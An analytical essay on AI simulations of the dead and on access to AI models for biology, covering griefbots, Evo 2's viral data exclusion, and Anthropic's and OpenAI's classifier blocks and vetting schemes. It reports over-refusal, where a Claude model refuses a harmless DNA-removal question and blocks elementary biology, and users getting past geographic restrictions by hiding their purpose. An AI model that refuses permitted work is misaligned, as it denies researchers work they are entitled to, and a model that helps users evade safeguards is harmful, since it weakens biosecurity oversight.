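Several companies have sold or demonstrated chatbots, voices and videos that imitate the dead, using old messages, recordings or a relative's description. Researchers call these griefbots or deadbots. A blind person can ask a friend before having her glasses recognise him, but someone who wants to talk to a dead parent again can't get the parent's permission unless they discussed it before the death. Almost everyone eventually loses someone, so the group these products could serve is enormous, and few needs attract more sympathy. Yet companies appealed to grief when launching or demonstrating their products in only two of four prominent episodes, and in another, bereaved people objected.

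### Project December

The game developer Jason Rohrer created the website Project December in 2020 as a pandemic project, and he doesn't seem to have intended it for mourning. Visitors could talk to a warm, curious chatbot that Rohrer had named Samantha, after the AI in the film *Her*, or design their own, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée*. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 generated the replies. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* treats the site as an interactive artwork and quotes Rohrer's phrase for its effect, "spooky magic".

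Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, found that use for himself. Jason Fagone told his story in the San Francisco Chronicle in 2021. One September night, Barbeau opened the site's custom training page and gave a new chatbot the name of his dead fiancée, Jessica Courtney Pereira. He didn't expect it to work, but he was curious and he missed her. His first conversation with the simulation was by far the longest he had with it, Fagone told Nieman Storyboard, a site about narrative journalism. When Barbeau thanked the chatbot and said the talk had fulfilled something in him, it replied that he deserved happiness and added, "I will be here waiting for you." Those words were comforting, but they also gave a grieving man a reason to come back.

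After a user had shown what the product could do, Fagone, a journalist, made the wider case for mourners. More than 600,000 people in the US and Canada had died of COVID-19 in a year and a half, often suddenly, and he asked how many survivors would gladly try such a technology.

On 1 September 2021, Rohrer announced that OpenAI had emailed him "Samantha's death sentence", NDTV reported. OpenAI was withdrawing his access to its models because it feared misuse. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) adds that OpenAI reportedly cited a failure to follow its safety guidelines. Those guidelines did not ban simulations of the dead. In their 2023 version, a chatbot that imitated a real person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated", and historical public figures were exempt. A dead fiancée can't consent, but Rohrer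 could have labelled a chatbot that imitated her as simulated. OpenAI was probably worried mainly about a tool that let anyone build any character with few safeguards, so the episode is a poor example of a company refusing to serve mourners.

Rohrer suspended the site, then reopened it with what he called his own patent-pending technology. By 2023 it was charging a small fee and offering to "simulate the dead". The site began marketing itself to grieving people only after OpenAI's involvement had ended, when OpenAI no longer had any control over how it treated its users.

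### A grandmother in two advertisements

Amazon appealed to grief when it first showed Alexa, its voice assistant, imitating a person's voice. At a company conference in Las Vegas on 22 June 2022, Alexa's head scientist, Rohit Prasad, played a video in which a child asks whether Grandma can finish reading *The Wizard of Oz*. Alexa agrees in its usual voice and then reads in the grandmother's. Digital Trends reported that the system needed less than a minute of recorded speech. Prasad mentioned how many people had lost someone during the pandemic. Michigan Public's *Amazon's Alexa could soon speak in a dead relative's voice* (2022) quotes him as saying that AI couldn't remove the pain of loss but could "definitely make their memories last". He also had a commercial interest in a warmer Alexa. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon demos Alexa reading ‘The Wizard of Oz’* (2022) reports that he spoke of the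 "companionship relationship" people have with the device.

The feature could copy the voice of anyone, alive or dead, as Fortune (2022) pointed out, and critics quickly raised concerns about scams. Screenshot's *Amazon’s Alexa could soon talk to you* reported that Amazon gave few details and no firm launch date. It is therefore unclear what proof Amazon would have required that a speaker had died or consented, or whether it ever released the feature. Many families had a narrower alternative, since a living grandmother can record herself reading a book. Cloning adds books she never recorded and helps families who never thought to record her.

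2wai, an app co-founded by the former Disney Channel actor Calum Worthy, used a similar family in an advertisement that Worthy posted on 11 November 2025. A pregnant woman asks her mother for advice over the phone, and the viewer then learns that the mother is dead and the figure on the screen is an avatar (The Independent, *Former Disney star sparks controversy with AI app*, 2025). The baby also grows up talking to the avatar. Worthy captioned the advertisement, "What if the loved ones we've lost could be part of our future?"

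The woman in the advertisement had filmed her mother for three minutes while she was alive, so the mother at least took part. But three minutes of video can't contain much of what the mother knew about pregnancy. Unless the family supplied far more material, most of the avatar's advice would have to come from the underlying model, though the daughter would see her mother giving it. 2wai nevertheless promised an avatar that "even shares the same memories", according to Katie Couric Media's *Swipe To Live Forever*. The product was also much broader than the advertisement suggests, since it let people make a "digital twin" of themselves. Worthy described the app as a social network for avatars in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Disney Star Calum Worthy Underfire For 'Sick' AI App*.

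The Daily Dot called the advertisement emotionally manipulative, and many others reacted with disgust. In a monitoring entry, *AI App 2wai Faces Backlash for Simulating Conversations with Deceased Loved Ones* (2025), the OECD noted fears that the app would disrupt grieving but found no report of harm. It is unclear whether 2wai changed anything in response.

### Sora and the famous dead

OpenAI launched Sora, an app that generates realistic videos with its Sora 2 model, in autumn 2025. The app allowed celebrities' likenesses only if the celebrity was dead, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the app's legal questions. Users were soon making videos of Michael Jackson, Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. Williams's daughter, Zelda, begged people to stop sending her such clips (Engadget, *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*). King's daughter,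 Bernice, said users were showing her father in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Fortune, 2025).

About three weeks after the launch, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his estate's request. It defended the original policy by citing "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", and didn't mention mourners. But it said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025)). From then on, an estate or authorised representative could ask OpenAI to stop the use of a likeness.

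This was a real concession, but it left the work of opting out to families. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* objected that the dead were included unless someone opted them out, and cited a Hollywood agency executive who said there was no formal process for doing so. A family had to find out about the videos, decide who spoke for it and get OpenAI's attention. Most families probably couldn't do all of that within weeks, as King's estate could.

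In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was ending the app, according to InsideHook's *OpenAI Won’t Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot*. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company was then dropping projects its executives considered peripheral, so the complaints about depictions of the dead may have had little to do with the decision.

### What mourners report

Three interview studies come closest to showing whether these tools help. In *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed 10 mourners who had used chatbots, mostly Project December or the companion app Replika. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues let 16 people try a prototype. Li and Lan interviewed 26 users in China for *Remember You* (2026).

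| Study | Who took part | Time spent with a simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xygkou and colleagues | 10 mourners, nine of them men; five had simulated the dead person | About three weeks to five years, among those five |
| Manning and colleagues | 16 people, ten of whom chose a grandparent | Two chats of about 20 minutes each |
| Li and Lan | 26 users, most of them women in their twenties and thirties | 1 to 24 months |

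Most participants in all three studies were positive. Xygkou and colleagues describe the feedback as "almost overwhelmingly positive", and many of their interviewees had wanted to settle something the death had interrupted. One man had never been close to his father and found it "strangely therapeutic" to use a simulation to have the conversation they had never had. A woman in Li and Lan's study felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the simulation felt like forgiveness, though she knew it wasn't real.

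Many mourners said they still valued their friends and family, contrary to Xygkou and colleagues' worry that they would withdraw from other people. Some found the chatbot useful because it spared their friends another conversation about the same loss. One user said that talking to people had been more effective.

Manning and colleagues tested a possible safeguard, a chatbot that describes the dead person in the third person, like a family archivist, instead of speaking as them. A researcher used GPT-4 to produce both versions of each dead person. The archivist was meant to keep more distance, and a few participants preferred it, including one who found the other version "almost too real". But several began calling the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself, so designers can't rely on third-person wording to stop users from treating a chatbot as the dead person.

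Accuracy mattered less to these participants than tone. One man lost interest when the chatbot greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, although it had the stepfather's background right. A false statement in the right tone, however, may go unnoticed. One of Li and Lan's interviewees showed a simulation of her grandmother an old photo, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the scarf or the software had invented it. Another user admitted that she was gradually forgetting her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. Memory changes without software too, and photo albums also leave out bad days, but unlike an album, a simulation can produce new events.

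Some of the most dramatic benefits came from chatbots that didn't imitate the dead. A widower who used Replika as a romantic partner said he believed it had saved his life. He began visiting his parents for coffee again and going to restaurants. For a mourner who needs someone to listen at two in the morning, an ordinary companion chatbot is a narrower alternative, although it has its own risks of dependence. Imitation probably adds the most for people who still have something to say to one particular person. In Xygkou and colleagues' interviews, these were mainly people who had lost a relative suddenly or after a difficult relationship.

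### The missing trials

None of the three studies had a comparison group, which matters a great deal because grief usually eases with time. Xygkou and colleagues say that about one bereaved person in ten has prolonged grief disorder, a lasting and disabling form of grief. A mourner who feels better after six months with a chatbot might well have felt better without it.

The samples also over-represent satisfied users. Xygkou and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots, with help from the makers of Project December and Replika, and write that this may be why they found nobody who had failed to connect with one. Li and Lan found their interviewees on social media pages about digital mourning. Both samples largely miss people who tried a simulation once and hated it, and people who used one heavily but stopped because it was making them worse. Manning and colleagues avoided part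 of this problem by giving participants the tool, but only two of their 16 participants had lost the person within the past year. A forty-minute session with a simulation of a grandfather who died ten years ago can't show how one affects someone in the first weeks after a death.

In a newer interview study, *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, members of the public described what they think griefbots could do, such as soften the shock of a sudden death. These hopes help explain demand, but they aren't evidence that griefbots help.

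Better evidence is feasible, because researchers already run controlled trials of other digital tools for bereaved people. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 177 older adults with symptoms of prolonged grief to an online programme or an active control group. A trial of a grief app for adolescents, *Effects and User-Reported Experiences of a Self-Management Mobile Health App*, gave its control group a simple website and measured both groups' symptoms at two, six and twelve months. Another app, My Grief, reduced bereaved parents' symptoms in the short term in a randomised trial. In *A 1‐year follow‐up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief*, Eisma, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) then surveyed users for a year.

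A company that wanted to show that its simulations help could use the same design. The most informative version would compare a chatbot that imitates the dead person with an equally capable one that doesn't. This would isolate the effect of the imitation, which raises most of the objections.

### Three imagined services

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska explore the risks by inventing three companies that would be technically possible and legal today, and imagining what goes wrong for their customers. These fictional cases can't show how common such harms are, but they are useful for finding faults that a brief interview would miss.

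In the first, a woman named Bianca uploads messages from her late grandmother to an app called MaNana. She can't afford the monthly fee of 50 euros, so she takes the free version, which includes advertising. One evening, as she cooks carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the simulation suggests that she order it from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother. She can delete her account but not the simulation.

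The second company, Paren't, serves bereaved children. A dying mother trains a simulation of herself for her eight-year-old son, with her husband's full agreement. When the boy speaks of her in the past tense, the simulation corrects him, and later it begins to describe a meeting with him in person. The boy is confused, even though everyone involved meant well and the mother gave better consent than any dead person in the real episodes is known to have given.

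In the third story, a dying man secretly signs up with a service called Stay and names his two adult children as its intended users. His son doesn't want to take part but gets a stream of reminders, some generated by the simulation of his father. His daughter finds the simulation comforting at first and then exhausting. When she asks the company to switch it off, the company refuses because her father had made the arrangement.

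Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska draw several proposals from these stories. They propose that both the person imitated and the intended user should consent, and that only adults should have access. Companies should warn users of the psychological risks before they start, much as films warn viewers with epilepsy about flashing images. Companies should also let relatives retire a simulation in a dignified way, and should retire it automatically after long disuse. Hollanek told the University of Cambridge that a dignified retirement might involve a digital funeral, and that nobody should use a simulation for advertising.

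Companies have no good excuse for ignoring the proposals on advertising and retirement, which would take almost nothing away from mourners. Any retirement ceremony should be optional, though, because some people will just want to delete the simulation.

The age limit would exclude some children who might benefit. One father in Xygkou and colleagues' study built a simulation of his own late father. On special days, his daughter talks to it about the grandfather she never met, and her father answers the questions it can't. This seems fairly harmless, and perhaps good for her. But her father sits beside her, which a company can't guarantee for its other customers, and nobody has studied how regular use affects bereaved children. An adults-only rule is reasonable until someone does. It would have ruled out the use shown in Amazon's demonstration and the teenage grandson's use in 2wai's advertisement.

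Consent is the weakest part of the scheme. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject a ban on simulating relatives without permission, partly because companies would struggle to verify that the dead had agreed. They suggest that companies instead ask users questions, such as whether the dead person ever said how they wanted to be remembered. A thoughtful user might reconsider, but others will click through, as customers of voice cloning services do when they have to tick a box confirming that they have the right to a voice.

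The proposals are also aimed at companies that specialise in simulating the dead, but many mourners don't use one. In Li and Lan's study, 17 of the 26 users had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, alone or with other tools. They described the dead person to it, shared memories and corrected it when it sounded wrong. Rules for specialist firms would help these people only if the makers of general assistants adopted those rules too.

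### Whose permission, and whose risk

Alexis Bogan, the patient in OpenAI's preview, was copying her own voice for her own use. She could refuse, complain about the result or stop. Imitations of the dead benefit someone other than the person copied, who can do none of those things. Hollanek told the Polish news agency PAP that posthumous chatbots can speak in someone's name without that person's approval (Polskie Radio, 2025). Permission given in advance helps, but a woman who agrees to an avatar can't know what a later model will make it say, and she can't change her mind after she dies.

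Companies could limit their products to people who recorded themselves and gave consent while alive. HereAfter AI comes close to this. As Manning and colleagues describe it, relatives can ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. This approach works much like voice banking for patients and leaves out the same sort of people. Those who lost someone without warning, as many did during the pandemic, may have the most left unresolved with the person who died, but they are the least likely to have a recording or any evidence of consent.

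Families disagree, so asking them doesn't settle the matter. Manning and colleagues note that a simulation that comforts one relative may seem to another to violate the dead person's dignity. OpenAI dealt with this in Sora by listening to whoever legally represented a public figure. This can work for an estate with lawyers, whatever the law on likenesses of the dead requires, but it offers little guidance when one sister wants to talk to a simulation of their mother every night and the other can't bear the thought. The first sister probably shouldn't need the second's permission to use it privately, just as she wouldn't need permission to reread old letters. But if she shares the simulation with the whole family or posts videos of it, the second sister has a much stronger claim to object, because she is directly affected.

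A simulation of the dead may harm the mourner it was meant to help, whereas the main risk of voice cloning and face recognition usually fell on people other than those who benefited. Lindemann (2022) argues in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* that these systems can damage bereaved users' well-being because they shape emotions during grief, when people may be torn between accepting a death and denying it. One of Xygkou and colleagues' interviewees, who had simulated his fiancée, warned that in active grief you are "not in your right mindset" and might use the tool in a way that hurts you. Participants in Manning and colleagues' study had similar fears, but more for others than for themselves. One thought her brother, who was still asking months later how their grandmother could have done this to him, might become addicted to looking for an answer.

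The mourner also depends on the company, because a software fault, a change of model or a decision like OpenAI's in 2021 can take the simulation away without warning. Some users may experience that as a second loss.

### Adults who choose to mourn this way

Many people would reply that this is nobody else's business. Adults talk at gravesides, keep voicemails for decades and set a place at the table for someone who has died, and nobody asks them for clinical evidence. Grief therapists sometimes encourage patients to write letters to the dead or imagine talking with them. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls the case for restricting griefbots "affective paternalism", meaning it overrides people's judgement about their own feelings.

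The mourners in these studies had some reason to distrust other people's views on how to grieve. A friend told one of Li and Lan's interviewees that what was done was done and she had to move on. A man in Xygkou and colleagues' study complained that society expects people to reach closure on schedule. Most users also seemed to understand that they were talking to a chatbot, and many of Li and Lan's interviewees had set limits for themselves.

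This reply is convincing against a ban on private use by adults, who don't have to prove that a way of mourning works before being allowed to try it. It is also a good answer to Lindemann's proposal to regulate such chatbots as medical devices, at least for people who want comfort or company rather than treatment. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who share many of Lindemann's worries, also find that proposal too restrictive.

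A company that advertises its product as a help in grief, however, is making a claim about results, and so far it has little evidence beyond interviews with willing users. An adult's freedom to mourn also doesn't extend to children or entitle a company to make a simulation of a dead woman deliver advertisements. If anything, respect for mourners' choices supports the plainer safeguards, because turning the simulation off, as the daughter in the story about Stay chose to do, is also a choice about how to grieve.

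Freedom to mourn also has little bearing on how widely a company should release the underlying tool. A widow can talk to a simulation of her husband without anyone selling software that copies any living person from a minute of speech. Amazon presented the two as one product in its demonstration. Separating them completely would be hard, because asking the widow for a death certificate would be unkind and wouldn't prove that her husband had agreed. The release decision matters little for text chatbots, because mourners use general assistants that are already public. It matters much more for voices and video, where a stranger can use the same copy to deceive someone who is still alive.

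## Cures as the case for AI models of biology

Companies that build AI models for biology say their work could lead to treatments for diseases that now have none. As many people could benefit as in the case of mourning, since almost everyone falls seriously ill one day or loves someone who does. The possible harm is much greater than in the other cases, because a model that helps a scientist develop a vaccine might help someone else make a biological weapon.

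Patients are also further removed from the product. Alexis Bogan types into her voice app herself, but a person with a rare disease will probably never use a model of biology. That person would benefit only if a scientist used one to find a drug and the drug then passed its trials, perhaps a decade later.

### What the developers promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known promise of cures from AI in a 2024 essay. He predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which biology would advance as much in five to ten years as it otherwise would in 50 to 100, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). He thought this could prevent nearly all infectious disease, greatly reduce cancer deaths, and bring effective treatments for genetic disorders and Alzheimer's.

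OpenAI cited medical need when it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind for Life Sciences Research*, OpenAI said that an American drug takes about 10 to 15 years to get from the discovery of a target in the body to approval, that only one in ten drugs entering clinical trials succeeds, and that 300 million people worldwide have rare diseases and are waiting for better treatments.

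*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* states a more modest aim for Evo 2, a model of DNA from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners. Its abstract says they published the model "to accelerate the exploration" of biology.

### Why treatments and weapons need the same skills

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking or activating it. A model that designs proteins can propose a molecule that will attach to a given target, but the user chooses the target and the purpose. A model that plans experiments can suggest the next step or explain why the last one failed, whatever the experiment is for.

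Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of ordinary medical projects where a request for help could look alarming out of context. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a safety system can't judge whether a request is dangerous from its text alone, since the same question may be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Without that information, the system will refuse some honest scientists and answer some dangerous people. Wybitul proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken steps toward this, but Evo 2's developers could not, because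 they wanted anyone to be able to download the model.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 learned from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, taken from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. It predicts the next letter in a genome much as a chatbot predicts the next word. A mutation is more likely to be harmful if the model gives the resulting sequence a low probability, so Evo 2 can help identify harmful mutations without being trained to do so. Its developers showed this with BRCA1, a gene in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. The model can also write new sequences as long as a small genome.

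The developers released the weights, the code and the training data in 2025. They could not monitor users or recall copies, so their main safeguard was to exclude some viruses from the training data. They left out those that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, animals and plants. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause disease in people. Researchers call this method data exclusion or data filtering. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, also removed viral sequences from the training data of the version they published.

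A geneticist who wants to know whether a patient's BRCA1 mutation is dangerous loses little from the exclusion of some viruses from Evo 2's training data. The open release helps her, because her hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' DNA there. The training data still includes bacteria-infecting viruses, which some doctors use to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

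The model is less useful to scientists who work on vaccines and antiviral drugs, because its training data excludes the viruses they study. The exclusion probably affects some gene therapies too. Many of these use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, and a rule that excludes viruses by the type of organism they infect removes harmless ones along with deadly ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much medical work the exclusion has prevented.

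It is also unclear how much protection data filtering gives. Researchers from Princeton, the University of Maryland, the company Scale and two safety organisations tested open models of biology for dangerous knowledge. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that such knowledge may survive in a model's hidden layers, and that people can recover it with common techniques such as fine-tuning and probing. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, while probing reads the model's internal numbers for information that does not appear in its normal output.

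This is a serious problem for a model that nobody can withdraw. But a model that scores better on a test about viruses has not produced a virus. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* notes that making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is still slow and expensive, which delays treatments and would also delay a weapon. Excluding viral data therefore seems a good trade-off for Evo 2, whose best-demonstrated medical use doesn't need that data. It would be a poor defence on its own for a much more capable open model, especially if the missing data were easy to find elsewhere. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

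### How Anthropic blocked biology and then began to vet biologists

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter safeguards and allowed exemptions for vetted scientific users. It went much further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with almost all biology questions blocked. It had judged that the model could give someone building a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

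The block relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for protected topics. When a classifier detects such a topic, it sends the request to a less capable model, so the user usually gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic deliberately set the boundary wide enough to catch many questions that were almost certainly harmless. It wrote that it would otherwise have had to delay the model's release to everyone by weeks or months.

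In the other cases, companies cited a sympathetic group when they released or demonstrated a product. Here, programmers and office workers got Fable 5 quickly because Anthropic had blocked biologists from using the model's strongest abilities, even though the company calls biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good. That decision was reasonable if the danger was as great as Anthropic believed. It also shows that a company can make a strong medical argument for a model and still release it without its medical research functions.

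In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what was harmless. Fable 5 could then help with lab results, symptoms and much clinical work. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

Professionals can apply for Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with looser safeguards for vetted users. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Entry was by invitation, according to R&D World, and Mythos was available only to American organisations. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply to the programme, which Anthropic's *Introducing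 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described as recently expanded.

Vetted users can still lose access through no fault of their own. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an earlier period when Mythos 5 was unavailable to customers. The company restored it to a set of American organisations after the government lifted export controls. A laboratory halfway through a project would have had to stop or switch models.

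### OpenAI's routes for institutions

OpenAI has several access schemes for biologists, which differ in the models they cover and the institutions they accept. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes one for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models, and *Request access* is the equivalent form for GPT-Rosalind.

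| Scheme | What it offers | Who can get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's special access programme | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Selected institutions with service agreements, after a review that covers biosafety and security |
| OpenAI's trusted access for biology | Mainline models for legitimate biological work | Vetted organisations that describe themselves and their planned uses |
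| GPT-Rosalind preview | OpenAI's most capable models for life-science research | Eligible institutions doing beneficial research under strong security and governance controls |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos and other models with looser biology safeguards | Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting; Mythos went first to American ones |

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company also gives access to vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats. They have an unusually direct reason to need dangerous knowledge, since designing a test for a pathogen requires knowing a good deal about it.

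Neither company appears to have published how many organisations have applied to these schemes, how many it has accepted, or how long a decision takes. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and institutions* (2026) says the company has supported hundreds of projects, but these include projects in physics, climate science and mathematics, and the support is mostly free or discounted use. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that, as of August, biologists and chemists with this support were still limited to Opus models.

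The forms are designed for institutions, which a company can check more easily than individuals. A university hospital has a biosafety committee and a legal department to handle the paperwork. A two-person charity for a disease with a few hundred patients may have neither, and a good laboratory in a country where a neglected disease is common may be outside the regions Anthropic serves. Anthropic has said it wants to develop treatments for rare diseases. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company has also said it wants to develop them for diseases it thinks drug companies neglect. The researchers who know most about such diseases may be among the least able to pass institutional vetting.

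Anthropic made some allowance for rare-disease research through a grant scheme that took applications until 2 August 2026. The company told applicants in *Rare disease research grants* that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". The scheme was open to small nonprofits and offered credits for Opus and other models approved for biology.

### What blocked researchers lose

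Fable 5 drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers at launch for rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test of AI models on a question written by Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham. The question was about a method for removing a patient's own DNA from a sample, which makes it easier to find the microbe causing an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick graded the best two open-weight answers at 85 percent and Opus 5's at 75 percent. One of the 85 percent answers, from DeepSeek's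 model, cost five cents and took less than four minutes.

This was one question with one judge, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses. But the refusal gave no protection, because anyone could get a better answer from a model without that safeguard. The honest researcher also lost little once he knew where else to ask. The author also complains that the safeguards are erratic. Opus refused a basic question about DNA structure in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

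Blocking makes more sense for difficult work that only the strongest models can do, but honest researchers doing that work have no good substitute. A vaccine team that can't use the best model may choose a worse design or spend months on something the model could have done in days. Nobody seems to have added up these delays, and they would be hard to count because scientists rarely know what a blocked answer would have led to.

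The published error rates don't show how often the safeguards interrupt professional biology research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average covers all users and topics, and a virologist might have triggered them nearly every time. In August Anthropic announced that its update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. In September it described the same figure as a cut in false alarms about elementary biology and medical questions, which excludes professional research.

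Outsiders also can't tell from a cut of 85 percent how many harmless requests the system still blocks unless Anthropic gives the starting rate. OpenAI's refusal figures for face recognition had the same weakness. To judge the biology safeguards, an outsider would need to know what share of ordinary research questions they block and what share of dangerous ones they miss.

### From a designed protein to a medicine

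The best-measured results so far come from the laboratory. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two Claude models had designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). A month later Anthropic reported that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. Two outside organisations tested those designs.

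For three of the targets, the new proteins attached ten times more strongly than the best entries in a public design competition. One of the three was a protein of the Nipah virus, which often kills the people it infects. Anthropic notes an exception for the Nipah protein, where a competitor's design that attached to a different part of it was about as strong.

These are impressive results for an early step in making a drug. They don't show that a protein is safe, reaches the right part of the body or makes anyone better. Axios reported that, as of April 2026, only a few drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached clinical trials, and none designed entirely by AI had completed phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval. Models have improved a great deal since then, but trials take years, and few of the newest models' designs can have entered them. Eric Kauderer-Abrams,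 Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that laboratory work would remain "the final test" in biology for a while.

The lack of approved drugs is weak evidence that the promise is false, because a drug designed in 2025 would hardly have had time to reach patients. But it means that anyone weighing a release today has to treat the cures as a forecast, whereas Bogan's doctors could show a patient who was already using her new voice.

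Anthropic's tests also suggest that its strongest model adds less to protein design than its reputation might imply. On a test of designing new binders, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, while Opus 5.5, from a less capable line, scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off. For this task, a vetted laboratory might therefore gain nearly as much from Opus with looser safeguards as from Mythos, and the safeguards seem to matter more than the choice of model.

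### A named treatment or a general hope

The medical argument is strongest when a scientist can name the treatment and explain why developing it requires the withheld ability. A team designing an antibody against Nipah virus can make this case because it has to work with a dangerous virus and design molecules, and Fable blocks both. A team developing a live vaccine could also make it.

Much valuable medical work doesn't need dangerous AI capabilities. According to Anthropic's page on its rare-disease grants, a small nonprofit that studies extremely rare genetic diseases uses Claude to follow drug regulations, analyse experimental data and draft filings. Its patients are as sympathetic as any, but most of that work needs no help with viruses or toxins. If a filter blocks it, the developer should fix the filter rather than unlock help with virology for everyone.

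Defenders of wider access can reply that nobody knows in advance which research will lead to a cure. A rule requiring scientists to name a treatment would have excluded those who studied snake venom before captopril was developed. This is a good objection to narrow vetting criteria, and a gatekeeper should accept exploratory research from a competent laboratory even if its link to a disease is still unclear.

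The same reply supports a general release much less. Scientists need room to explore, but most people who would get the capability from a public app have no laboratory to test a molecule in. The honest users who would gain more from a general release than from vetted access are mainly researchers whom vetting misses, such as independent scientists and laboratories in countries the companies don't serve. There may be many of them, but far fewer than the 300 million patients in OpenAI's argument.

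### When a small risk outweighs many delays

Anthropic defends its blocks by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so preventing it is worth frustrating many honest users. Suppose that blocking a model delays by six months a treatment that would save 2,000 lives a year. The delay would then lead to 1,000 deaths. Suppose also that opening the model to everyone adds a one in 5,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million people. The expected loss from opening it is 2,000 lives, so under these assumptions the block is justified, even though the attack will almost certainly never happen.

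These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the answer. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 50,000, the expected loss falls to 200 lives and the block does more harm than good. If the chance stays at one in 5,000 but the block delays ten such treatments, 10,000 people die because of the delay, and the risk no longer justifies the block. The decision therefore requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe and the cure each are, since knowing that both are possible doesn't settle it.

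The public evidence on the risk is limited. Anthropic's tests included attempts by experts to misuse Mythos 5.1 and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. The company concluded that the model did not reach its next risk tier. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this judgement rests largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic has published no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Outside reviewers might find the danger greater or smaller than Anthropic thinks.

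In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The researchers had reportedly evaded geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic cut off their access but does not know whether they wanted to make a weapon. Some may have been doing ordinary science from a country where Claude isn't available.

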